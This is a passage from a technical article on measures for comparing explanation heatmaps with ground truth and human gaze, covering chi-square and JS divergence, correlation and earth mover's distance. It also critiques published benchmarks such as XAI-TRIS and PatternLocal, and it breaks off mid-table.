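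Because of the division, the same gap adds more to $D$ where both maps are faint. A pixel with 0.1 in one map and 0 in the other adds 0.1, while a pixel with 0.5 and 0.4 adds only 0.011. Either pixel would lower SIM by 0.05. Chi-square difference therefore penalizes stray mass in an empty background more than imprecise values at a peak.

A flat map again provides a baseline. If the ground truth spreads its mass evenly over a share $r$ of the image, the flat map scores

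$$D=\frac{2(1-r)}{1+r}.$$

The flat map's chi-square score is 1.99 for the smallest single target of Arras and colleagues and 1.57 for the largest. It would be close to perfect for a gaze map that covers most of the image.

### Why the two measures nearly coincide

JS divergence and chi-square difference look unrelated, but both depend on the same quantity, the relative difference between the maps at each pixel:

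$$t(u)=\frac{P(u)-Q(u)}{P(u)+Q(u)}.$$

It is 0 where the maps agree and ±1 where only one of them has mass. Rewriting the measures in terms of $t$ gives

$$1-\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_u A(u)\,|t(u)|,\qquad \tfrac12 D=\sum_u A(u)\,t(u)^2,\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\sum_u A(u)\,g(t(u)),$$

where, in nats,

$$g(t)=\tfrac{1+t}{2}\log(1+t)+\tfrac{1-t}{2}\log(1-t)=\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{t^4}{12}+\frac{t^6}{30}+\dots$$

Since $A$ sums to one, all three are weighted averages over the pixels. SIM averages the size of the relative difference and $D$ averages its square. The function $g$ is close to half the square when $t$ is small and rises to log 2, or 0.69, when $t$ is 1. The ratio of $g(t)$ to $2t^2$ therefore stays between 1/4 and 0.347 at every pixel, which gives

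$$\tfrac14 D\;\le\;\mathrm{JS}\;\le\;\tfrac{\log 2}{2}\,D\approx 0.347\,D.$$

Taneja (2005), in *Bounds on Non-Symmetric Divergence Measures in Terms of Symmetric Divergence Measures*, credits this result to Flemming Topsøe. For the noisy map, where $D$ is 0.50, the JS divergence must lie between 0.125 and 0.173 nats, and its actual value is 0.164. In bits, the upper limit is half of $D$.

Reporting both measures therefore adds little evidence beyond reporting one. If the measures rank two methods differently, the methods' scores were probably close.

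SIM is less closely related to the other two measures, because squaring gives small relative differences much less weight. But all three rank the four example maps in the same order, and all three are sensitive to blur. Blurring the attribution maps as in the earlier sections lowers $D$ to 0.33 for the sharp map and raises it to 0.71 for the noisy one, so the sharp map moves into first place, as it did under SIM.

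### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation compares how the two maps vary around their averages. For maps that sum to one over $n$ pixels, both averages are $1/n$:

$$r(P,Q)=\frac{\sum_u (P(u)-\frac1n)(Q(u)-\frac1n)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (P(u)-\frac1n)^2\;\sum_u (Q(u)-\frac1n)^2}}.$$

The noisy map scores a perfect 1, because adding a constant background doesn't change the correlation and the rest of that map is proportional to the ground truth. The sharp map scores 0.67 and the shifted map −0.25. The flat map has the same value at every pixel, so its score is 0/0, which software may report as 0 or as an error.

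Correlation also does not depend on how large the variation is. A map that is flat except for pixels 4 and 5, which are 1% above the others, has a correlation of 1 with the ground truth, but its $D$ is close to the flat map's 1.33. JS divergence and chi-square difference have the opposite weakness. When the ground truth is spread over most of the image, both are low for any other spread-out map, even if its faint peaks are in the wrong places.

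### Six explanation methods against human gaze

Stefani and colleagues used all three measures. They trained three kinds of networks to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, and compared the attribution maps with human gaze using the normalisation described earlier. The measures come from Ruiu and colleagues, who also recorded the gaze data for the faces.

The convolutional network was a ResNet-50, which they explained with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights it by the drop in the class score. They trained two versions of a Vision Transformer (ViT), one with all its weights free to change and one with nearly all of them frozen at their pretrained values, and explained both with ViTLRP, a form of LRP for transformers. The third kind of model was Vision Mamba, which processes the image patches as a sequence with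 a running internal state. They explained it with MambaLRP.

The table gives average scores on the test images, where $r$ is the correlation. JS and chi-square are similarities, so higher is better in every column.

| Method | Birds, JS | Birds, chi-square | Birds, r | X-rays, JS | X-rays, chi-square | X-rays, r | Faces, JS | Faces, chi-square | Faces, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
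| Grad-CAM | 0.612 | 0.473 | 0.736 | 0.545 | 0.265 | 0.152 | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.680 |
| Score-CAM | 0.571 | 0.368 | 0.694 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.352 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.713 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.601 | 0.458 | 0.740 | 0.638 | 0.514 | 0.214 | 0.623 | 0.507 | 0.680 |
| ViTLRP | 0.539 | 0.287 | 0.605 | 0.482 | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.540 | 0.281 | 0.464 |
| ViTLRP, frozen ViT | 0.524 | 0.243 | 0.567 | 0.653 | 0.558 | −0.043 | 0.439 | −0.019 | 0.279 |
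| MambaLRP | 0.341 | −0.363 | 0.132 | 0.821 | 0.874 | −0.011 | 0.364 | −0.275 | −0.108 |

On each of the three datasets, JS and chi-square similarity rank the six methods in the same order, as expected from the bounds. Correlation ranks them similarly on birds and faces, with the three CAM methods ahead and MambaLRP last.

On the X-rays, however, MambaLRP ranks first by JS and chi-square similarity but fifth by correlation, with a correlation very close to zero. The network it explains was also the least accurate on these images, at 64%, compared with 81% for the fully trained ViT.

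MambaLRP's first place in the table is tentative because it is based on only 107 test X-rays. On the 976 training X-rays, Score-CAM led narrowly, with 0.743 to MambaLRP's 0.738 by JS and 0.747 to 0.734 by chi-square. MambaLRP's scores changed far more between the two sets than any other method's, and Stefani and colleagues suspect that MambaLRP has numerical problems.

They conclude from the high JS and chi-square similarities on the X-rays that MambaLRP highlights the right region, and from the correlation that its intensities within that region do not match the radiologist's gaze.

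### The printed formula and the printed scores

Before weighing that reading, it is worth checking what the JS scores are. Stefani and colleagues define JS similarity as one minus the divergence in base 2. In that base the divergence cannot exceed half of $D$, so

$$1-\text{JS similarity}\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(1-\text{chi-square similarity}).$$

The limit holds for every image, so it also holds for averages over images. For MambaLRP on the X-rays, the left side is 0.179 and the right side is 0.063, so the two printed scores cannot both follow from the printed formulas. The same is true of 16 of the 18 rows of test results.

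Assuming that the chi-square scores are correct, the bounds show which version of the JS measure could have produced the others.

| Quantity subtracted from 1 | Range allowed for MambaLRP on X-rays | Test rows that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, base 2 (as printed) | 0.045 to 0.063 | 2 of 18 |
| Divergence, natural log | 0.031 to 0.044 | 0 of 18 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.213 to 0.251 | 0 of 18 |
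| Distance, natural log | 0.177 to 0.209 | 18 of 18 |

The reported value is 0.179, and only the natural-log distance can produce it. SciPy's function returns that distance when no base is set, so someone likely called that function and subtracted the result from one. This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the study's public code should settle it.

If the inference is right, two maps with nothing in common would score 0.167 instead of 0, so MambaLRP's 0.341 on birds would be closer to the bottom of the scale than it looks. High scores would rise under the printed formula. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, MambaLRP's X-ray score would be about 0.95 and Score-CAM's about 0.90. The six methods would keep the same order on the X-rays, so the error would not explain why correlation ranks them differently.

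### The right region, or two nearly flat maps?

A simpler explanation for the X-ray scores is that the MambaLRP map and the gaze map may both be spread over almost the whole image. They would then share most of their mass regardless of where their faint peaks are, so JS and chi-square similarity would be high, while the correlation could easily be zero.

Two pairs of maps on the row of ten pixels show the difference. In the first pair, both maps give every pixel some probability. The ground truth has 0.14 on each of pixels 1 to 4 and 0.06 on each of pixels 5 to 8. The attribution map has 0.14 on each of pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6, and 0.06 on each of pixels 3, 4, 7 and 8. Both maps have 0.1 on each of the last two pixels.

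In the second pair, both maps put all their mass on pixels 3 to 6. The ground truth has 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.16 there, and the attribution map has 0.34, 0.16, 0.34 and 0.16. Stefani and colleagues describe this situation, in which the attribution map covers the right region but its intensities there are unrelated to those of the ground truth. The JS scores below are one minus the JS distance, computed with natural logarithms to match the version they seem to have used.

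| Pair | JS score | Chi-square similarity | Correlation | Chi-square similarity of a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spread over the row | 0.819 | 0.872 | 0 | 0.933 |
| Both confined to pixels 3 to 6 | 0.818 | 0.870 | 0.82 | 0.110 |
| MambaLRP and gaze, X-rays | 0.821 | 0.874 | −0.011 | not reported |

The first pair comes close to all three of MambaLRP's scores, while the second has a correlation of 0.82. A shared region raises the correlation even if the intensities inside it are unrelated, because both maps are high inside the region and zero outside it. If the region covers a share $r$ of the image and the intensities inside it typically vary by a fraction $v$ of their average, the correlation is about

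$$\frac{1-r}{1-r+v^2},$$

and $D$ is about $v^2$. With MambaLRP's $D$ of 0.126, a region covering half of the image would give a correlation of 0.80, and one covering 90% would still give 0.44. The correlation gets close to zero only if the region is almost the entire image, and then finding it is no achievement.

A few extremely bright pixels could be an exception. Correlation squares each pixel's difference from the average, so in an image of 200,704 pixels, one pixel with 1% of the mass can outweigh most of the rest. The JS score makes this exception unlikely. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* (2022) proves a tighter lower limit on JS divergence for a given $D$. Two maps reach this limit when their relative difference has the same size at every pixel. For MambaLRP the limit is 0.0318 nats, and the reported score implies a divergence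 of about 0.032 nats, so the differences between the two maps seem to be small and even, with little mass in isolated peaks.

This can be true even though Stefani and colleagues describe MambaLRP's focus on the X-rays as highly localised, because a heatmap can look focused when most of its mass lies in a faint background. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) made attribution maps for models that match brain scans to images. They scaled each map to sum to one and measured its entropy on a scale where 1 is a perfectly flat map. The averages were about 0.99, even for models whose heatmaps looked concentrated on objects. On a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, a map spread evenly over 90% of the image would score the same.

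It is less clear how MambaLRP would produce a nearly flat map, because setting its negative scores to zero should leave gaps where the map is zero. Each gap adds the gaze mass at that pixel to $D$, so on average no more than 12.6% of the gaze mass can lie in the gaps. In practice, min–max scaling may have come before the removal of negative scores. The scaling would turn every score near zero into a mid-level grey and leave no negative scores to remove. The published code could also show which step came first.

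The most direct test would be to score a uniform map against the same gaze maps. If it scored about as well as MambaLRP, the high similarities would show only that the radiologist's gaze maps were spread out. A much lower score would support Stefani and colleagues' reading. A uniform map would match MambaLRP's 0.874 if the gaze covered 88% of the image evenly.

The frozen ViT needs the same test. Stefani and colleagues suggest that keeping the pretrained features may give more meaningful explanations of medical images. Freezing raised the ViT's JS score on the X-rays from 0.482 to 0.653, but its correlation with gaze fell from 0.162 to −0.043, as one would expect if freezing had mainly made the maps flatter.

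## Earth mover's distance: how far the mass is from its target

SIM, KL divergence, JS divergence, chi-square difference and correlation all compare two maps one pixel at a time. They ignore which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would change none of the scores. The shifted map therefore has a SIM of 0 whether it is two pixels from the target or two hundred.

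Earth mover's distance (EMD) accounts for how far misplaced attribution is from where it should be. If the attribution map is heaps of earth and the ground truth is holes with the same total volume, EMD is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is mass multiplied by the distance it travels.

### Moving the mass

A transport plan states how much mass $f(u,v)$ goes from each pixel $u$ of the attribution map to each pixel $v$ of the ground truth. If $d(u,v)$ is the distance between the two pixels, then

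$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q)=\min_{f\ge 0}\sum_{u,v} f(u,v)\,d(u,v),\qquad \sum_v f(u,v)=P(u),\quad \sum_u f(u,v)=Q(v).$$

The first constraint requires the mass leaving each pixel of the attribution map to equal the mass at that pixel. The second requires the mass arriving at each pixel of the ground truth to equal the mass there. Because the total mass is one, EMD is also the average distance the mass travels under the optimal plan.

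On a row of pixels, there is no need to search for that plan. Consider the border between pixel $k$ and pixel $k+1$. If the attribution map has more mass to the left of the border than the ground truth has, the surplus must cross it, and crossing it means travelling one pixel. The same holds in the other direction for a shortage. If $F_P(k)$ is the running total of the map's mass up to pixel $k$, adding up the crossings gives

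$$\mathrm{EMD}(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|.$$

For the noisy map, the sum has nine terms:

| Border after pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, noisy map | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Running total, ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

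The differences add up to 1.1 pixels. The sharp map scores 0.5 because half of its mass moves one pixel. The shifted map scores 2.0 because all of its mass moves two pixels, and the flat map scores 2.2. The noisy map's score is exactly half of the flat map's because half of the noisy map is ground truth, which stays where it is.

The shifted map ranked last or tied for last on every overlap measure, but it scores better than the flat map on earth mover's distance. The margin is small, since a shift of three pixels would score 3.0, which is worse than the flat map's score.

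### Choices that change the number

The formula does not specify the ground distance $d$. Most studies of attribution maps use the straight-line distance between pixels. Squaring this distance would penalize distant errors much more heavily. Some fast implementations cap it instead, so that all moves beyond a certain length count equally. With a cap of one pixel, every move counts equally and EMD becomes 1 − SIM.

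EMD is slow to compute on large images because any pixel can send mass to any other, which makes the number of possible flows very large. Two images of 64 by 64 pixels have about 17 million pairs of pixels, and two of 448 by 448 have about 40 billion. Bylinskii and colleagues call EMD the most computationally intensive of the eight measures they compare. Shrinking both maps first reduces the computation. Their scores probably come from a coarser grid, because they report an average EMD of only 6.35 for a flat map. Moving mass by about six pixels at full resolution could not turn a flat map into gaze maps blurred with a standard deviation of 35 pixels.

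The table shows what capping, shrinking and blurring do to the four example maps. All scores are in original pixels.

| Map | EMD | Distance capped at 2 pixels | Both maps shrunk to 5 cells | Attribution map blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Noisy | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Shifted | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Flat | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

With the cap, the flat map again ranks ahead of the shifted one. Shrinking does the same and also moves the noisy map ahead of the sharp one, which restores SIM's order. Shrinking can change an EMD by at most one cell's diagonal, which is a small error when typical distances are many cells long, but here they are one cell or less.

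Blur has little effect on EMD because it can't change the EMD by more than the average distance it moves the mass. The same blur reversed the order of the sharp and noisy maps under SIM and chi-square difference, so EMD is a safer choice for comparing an explanation method that produces smooth blobs with one that produces speckle.

Entropic regularisation also saves time. It adds a term that favours plans with widely spread flows, which makes the problem much quicker to solve but moves some mass unnecessarily. If the strength of the term is one pixel, comparing the example's ground truth with itself gives a transport cost of 0.27 instead of 0, so a study that uses this method should report the strength. The XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and whitening studies described below use an exact solver from the Python Optimal Transport library.

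Bylinskii and colleagues' formula includes a penalty for unequal totals, which is zero for normalised maps. The calculation moves as much mass as the smaller total allows, then adds the difference between the totals multiplied by the largest distance in the image. On the row, if a map summed to 0.8 instead of 1, the penalty would be 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

Many studies divide EMD by the largest distance between any two pixels, which makes scores from images of different sizes easier to compare. Clark and colleagues then subtract the result from one, so higher is better. On their scale, the sharp map scores 0.94, the noisy map 0.88, the shifted map 0.78 and the flat map 0.76. Gjølbye and colleagues divide but do not subtract, so lower is better, though both groups call their score EMD.

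### The limit on a flat map's score

On a square image, a flat map can never do very badly by EMD, whatever the ground truth.

This is because, for any ground-truth map $Q$, we can send a fraction $Q(v)$ of the mass at every pixel of the flat map to each pixel $v$. This plan satisfies both constraints. It moves the mass an average distance equal to the average of $m(v)$ weighted by $Q$, where $m(v)$ is the average distance from $v$ to all pixels in the image. EMD is the smallest average distance over all valid plans, so the flat map's EMD is at most the largest value of $m$.

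The distance to a fixed point is a convex function, and so is an average of such functions. A convex function on a square is largest at a corner. For a square with sides of length $a$, polar coordinates give the average distance from a corner:

$$m_{\text{corner}}=\frac{2}{a^2}\int_0^{\pi/4}\!\!\int_0^{a/\cos\theta} r^2\,dr\,d\theta=\frac a3\left(\sqrt2+\ln(1+\sqrt2)\right)\approx 0.765\,a.$$

Dividing by the diagonal, $a\sqrt2$, gives 0.541. A flat map reaches this limit only when all of the ground truth lies in one corner. The calculation treats the image as a continuous square. With distances measured between pixel centres, the limit rises slightly, to 0.542 for a 64 by 64 pixel image and 0.553 for an 8 by 8 pixel image.

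On the scale of Clark and colleagues, a flat map on a 64 by 64 image therefore always scores at least 0.458. If the target is a single point in the centre, the average distance is half as long and the flat map scores 0.73. A map that scores 0.7 can therefore do worse than a flat map, which carries no information about the target. Dividing each map's EMD by the flat map's EMD would solve this. One minus that ratio is 0.77 for the sharp map, 0.5 for the noisy map, 0.09 for the shifted map and 0 for the flat map.

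EMD is tolerant of misplaced mass in a large image. By the same calculation, the flat map's EMD is about 171 pixels for a small target in the centre of a 448 by 448 photograph, so an attribution map that puts all its mass on a different object 150 pixels away would still have a lower EMD. People do not seem to judge maps this way. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a crowdsourced experiment in which participants chose the map that looked closest to the ground truth, and the resulting ranking of gaze models differed most from the rankings by KL divergence and EMD.

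### Mass between two targets

Bylinskii and colleagues write that if people looked at several places, EMD gives a better score to a prediction that falls between those places than to one that captures only some of them. An explanation method that made the first kind of prediction would highlight the empty background between two important objects.

The claim isn't quite right for two equally important points, because a map with all its mass at one position gets the same EMD anywhere on the line between them. Suppose the targets are pixels 3 and 8 of the row, with a mass of 0.5 each. If all the map's mass is on pixel 3, half of it must move five pixels, for an EMD of 2.5. If it is all on pixel 5, half must move two pixels and half three, which also gives 2.5. If one target has more than half of the importance, the best single position is on that target.

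Spreading out the prediction breaks the tie. Putting half the mass on pixel 5 and half on pixel 6 gives an EMD of 2.0, because each half goes to the nearer target. When the targets are two well-separated Gaussian blobs, predicting a single blob of the same width midway between them gives a lower EMD than predicting one exactly on either target. The difference is about 0.8 of the blur's standard deviation. Bylinskii and colleagues use a standard deviation of 35 pixels, which makes the difference about 28 pixels. Their claim therefore holds for blurred gaze maps, but the midway blob's advantage comes from the blur.

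With three targets, a map concentrated in the middle can have a lower EMD than one concentrated on a target, even without blur. If three equally important points form an equilateral triangle with side $L$, a map concentrated on one of them has an EMD of $0.667L$, while a map concentrated in the centre has an EMD of $0.577L$. Squaring the ground distance would favour the middle for two targets as well.

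### Near and distant omissions

A map with all its mass on one of two distant targets can score worse than a flat map. In the example with targets at pixels 3 and 8, the flat map has an EMD of 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the map on pixel 3. This matters because Clark and colleagues say their EMD score plays down omissions and emphasises false positives.

EMD is symmetric, so in general it doesn't penalise one kind of error more than the other. If the ground truth covers pixels 4 and 5 and the map marks only pixel 4, the map has an omission and scores 0.5. Swapping the ground truth and the map turns the omission into a false positive, and the score is still 0.5. But the two kinds of error usually occur in different places. Within a compact object, an omitted pixel is never far from a marked one, while a false positive can be anywhere in the image.

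Clark and colleagues' evidence involves only short distances. On an 8 by 8 image, a map of part of a small shape scored better than a map of the shape's outline. Bylinskii and colleagues' deletion test also involves only short distances, and EMD changed little because the deleted pixels were scattered among others that remained. They add that omissions far from any predicted mass increase EMD substantially.

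The simplest task Clark and colleagues use has this problem. The ground truth marks two places near opposite corners, and a network needs only one of them. Suppose the two targets are points, each a quarter of the way along the diagonal from its corner. If a network uses only one target, half of the mass in a correct map has to move half the length of the diagonal, so the map scores 0.75. A flat map scores higher, at 0.78. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and because of it they added importance mass accuracy, the share of mass inside the target.

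### Planted shapes and suppressor pixels

The XAI-TRIS benchmark (Clark et al., 2023) consists of 64-by-64-pixel images. Each contains one or two tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks, on a noisy background. A network has to sort the images into two classes, and the task has four versions.

| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
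| Multiplicative | The same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it |
| Rigid | A T or an L, at a random position and in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign |

Each task has three kinds of background: white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; the same noise after a wide Gaussian blur; and photographs. This gives twelve datasets of 40,000 images each.

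The blurred noise creates suppressor variables, which are inputs that are unrelated to the label on their own but help a model cancel the noise in another input, as in the subtraction example of Gjølbye and colleagues. A background pixel next to a tetromino shares most of its noise with the tetromino's own pixels, so subtracting its value from theirs leaves a cleaner view of the shape. Clark and colleagues give the example of a photograph whose background shows how bright the lighting is, which a network can use to correct the brightness of the object.

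*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* works out the weights when the noise in the two inputs matches only partly. Input $x_1$ is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise, and input $x_2$ is noise whose correlation with the noise in $x_1$ is $c$. If both noises have the same variance, the best linear classifier uses weights in the proportion

$$w_1:w_2=1:-c.$$

With $c=0.8$, the classifier computes $x_1-0.8\,x_2$, which removes 64% of the noise variance. An explanation that assigns importance in proportion to the sizes of the weights would give 44% of it to $x_2$.

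*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. The label and the noise both affect $x_1$. Among cases with the same $x_1$, a high $x_2$ means that noise accounts for more of $x_1$, so the label is more likely to be −1.

The accuracies Clark and colleagues report suggest that their networks exploit this. On the linear task, their convolutional network reached 90.1% with white noise, where the shape had a weight of 0.03 and the noise 0.97. With blurred noise it reached 99.9%, although the shape was fainter, with a weight of 0.02. The fully connected network's accuracy rose from 87.9% with white noise to 100% with blurred noise. Blurred noise makes the task easier because much of the noise at a pixel can be predicted from neighbouring pixels.

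The ground truth in XAI-TRIS excludes suppressor pixels. A pixel counts as important only if it is associated with the label statistically or by construction. The XOR task requires the second condition because each shape is positive in half of the images of either class, so a tetromino pixel on its own is no more related to the label than a background pixel is. The tetromino pixel becomes informative only in combination with the other shape. A suppressor also becomes informative only in combination with other pixels, so the designer's decision about which part of the image is signal separates the two. *cc-Shapley* notes that scoring each input on its own avoids crediting irrelevant inputs but misses interactions that are vital to a model's performance.

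### Edge filters as competitors

Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept those with a test accuracy of at least 80%. They scored sixteen explanation methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and several versions of SHAP. They also scored four maps that don't depend on the network: the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters, random noise, and the image itself with its negative values set to zero.

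No method was best throughout, and scores were usually lower on blurred noise than on white noise. With blurred noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly every explanation method on the rigid and XOR tasks. The filter doesn't use the network, so it cannot explain it. Its success reflects the benchmark, where crisp shapes on a smooth background are easy for an edge detector to find. In the rigid task the shapes were also very visible, because Clark and colleagues had to raise the shapes' weight to between 0.375 and 0.6 for the networks to learn the task.

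EMD and importance mass accuracy gave fairly consistent results. One exception was PatternAttribution, a method designed to ignore suppressors, which was clearly the best on the linear task with white noise by mass accuracy but not by EMD. The explanation methods did better on top-k precision, with most of them beating the baselines in most settings. This is probably because precision ignores faint mass spread over the background, while EMD counts the distance all of that mass must be moved.

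The baselines' scores on the rigid task also varied more from image to image under EMD than under mass accuracy. The limit on a flat map's score helps explain this. A map that spreads its mass evenly always has the same share inside a target of a given size, but its EMD can double when the target moves from the centre of the image to a corner.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website where researchers can upload the code of a new explanation method. The site runs the code on hidden test images and places the method on a leaderboard using EMD, precision and importance mass accuracy. Clark, Wilming and colleagues tested the prototype on XAI-TRIS and planned to add brain scans with artificial lesions. Anyone can download the trained networks, so every method explains the same ones. This removes a source of variation seen in the 2023 results, which differed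 considerably between networks of similar accuracy.

### Removing the correlations

If correlated noise causes the false positives, removing the correlations before training might help. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tested this in 2026 on a smaller version of XAI-TRIS, with 10,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in each dataset. Whitening transforms the pixels so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The study compared four such transforms and a related technique, partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part of its value that the other pixels cannot predict. It retrained the networks on each version of the data and again scored sixteen explanation methods.

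Three closely related transforms (sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation) raised the average scores almost to the level reached with white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. This was true for both EMD and precision, although the gains varied a lot between explanation methods.

Theory had suggested the opposite, because with two inputs, partial regression is the only one of the five techniques that reduces the suppressor's weight to zero. That result does not carry over to 64 pixels, where each residual is a mixture of all the other pixels. Cholesky whitening leaves the top-left pixel unchanged and adjusts the rest in reading order, so its result depends on an arbitrary pixel order.

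### Correcting the explanation instead

PatternLocal (Gjølbye et al., 2025) corrects the attribution map without changing the data or the network. It starts with a linear approximation of the network around one image, such as the one LIME produces. It then measures how strongly each input feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. A feature that the model uses only to cancel noise should not vary with the output, so its importance should be close to zero.

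They illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$ and $d$ is noise. The ideal classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\;s_1,\;s_1-s_2)$. If $s_1=1$ and $s_2=-1$, the gradient is $(-1,1,2)$, so half of the absolute importance falls on the suppressor, $x_3$, while PatternLocal gives it zero. However, the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood that extends equally in all directions, the inputs vary almost independently, so PatternLocal would return nearly the same weights as the gradient.

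On 64 by 64 images from XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal had clearly better EMD scores than the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with blurred noise, where the edge filters did as well or better. In a further experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the shapes' strength fixed and gradually replaced white noise with blurred noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse. This experiment isolates the effect of the suppressors better than the original benchmark, in which the shapes' strength also differed between backgrounds.

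The tuning procedure favours PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to minimise EMD against the ground truth on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient and several other methods had none.

### Brain scans on which the measures disagree

The same paper gives exact scores for a second benchmark, made from brain scans of 128 by 128 pixels. Each scan contains three to five artificial lesions, and a convolutional network must classify them as round or irregular. LIME and PatternLocal give one score to each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. In the table, EMD is a fraction of the diagonal and mass error is the share of the map's mass outside the lesions; lower is better for both. The last two columns include only scores above 0.9 of the maximum.

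| Method | EMD, whole map | Mass error, whole map | EMD, top scores | Mass error, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
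| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |

For whole maps, the two measures rank the nine methods almost identically, and PatternLocal comes second to last on both. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that testing only the top scores is more realistic, because users look only at the most important superpixels. On this test, PatternLocal comes first by EMD but sixth by mass error. Its EMD of 0.102 means that its mass is on average about 18 pixels from where it should be, and 83% of the mass lies outside the lesions. One would expect this from patches that overlap or lie next to a lesion but are larger than it. Gjølbye and colleagues report only a cut-off of 0.9, so it is unclear how much PatternLocal's lead depends on that choice.

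Integrated Gradients shows the opposite pattern. Keeping only the top scores raises the share of its mass on lesions from 11% to 46%, yet its EMD gets worse, from 0.101 to 0.166. The few brightest pixels probably cover only one or two of the lesions, so mass has to travel to the others. The mass error also varies greatly from scan to scan, so in some scans these pixels may miss the lesions entirely. If the first explanation accounts for much of the change, EMD penalizes omissions substantially when an image has several separate targets.

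Neither set of results includes a flat map, which contains no information, for comparison. If a scan had four small lesions, one at the centre of each quarter of the image, a flat map would have an EMD of 0.135. It would score worse if the lesions were closer together, up to about 0.27 if they were all near the middle. The whole-map scores of PatternLocal and LIME, 0.166 and 0.171, fall within that range, so they may be no better than a flat map's.

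## How the choice of measure reorders explanation methods

The table collects the scores of the four example maps, with no blur and no added constant.

| Measure | Better score | Sharp | Noisy | Flat | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | higher | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mass inside the target | higher | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Top-k precision | higher | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pointing game | higher | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
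| Pearson correlation | higher | 0.67 | 1.00 | undefined | −0.25 |
| KL divergence | lower | infinite | 0.51 | 1.61 | infinite |
| KL divergence, reversed | lower | 0.69 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| JS divergence, bits | lower | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Chi-square difference | lower | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| EMD, pixels | lower | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The noisy map ranks first on six of the ten measures and the sharp map on three, and they tie in the pointing game. The shifted map is last, alone or tied, on every measure except EMD, where the flat map is last. A perfect copy of the ground truth would get the best possible score on all ten, so the choice of measure matters only for imperfect maps, as real attribution maps always are. Published comparisons show similar reversals.

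### Thirteen explanation methods on planted shapes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2023) compared explanation methods using two measures, EMD and SIM (which they call MIN). They tested the methods on the TXUXI datasets, which build on the AIXI images with planted importance.

An AIXI image measures 128 by 128 pixels and contains at most six non-overlapping shapes. In AIXI-Shape, a shape's importance depends on whether it is a circle, a square or a cross. AIXI-Color contains only circles, and a circle's importance depends on which of three brightness levels it has. TXUXI puts the AIXI-Shape shapes on textured backgrounds. TXUXIv1 uses one background of black and white lines for every image, TXUXIv2 uses one wood texture for every image, and TXUXIv3 draws its backgrounds from 5,640 textures. Each version has 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, according to the data release, *TeXture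 Under eXplainable Insights* (2025).

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained the same convolutional network separately on each version, got nearly perfect predictions, and ran thirteen explanation methods with their default settings. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SIDU, like Score-CAM, uses the network's feature maps to decide which parts of the image to cover.

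| Method | v1, EMD | v1, SIM | v2, EMD | v2, SIM | v3, EMD | v3, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
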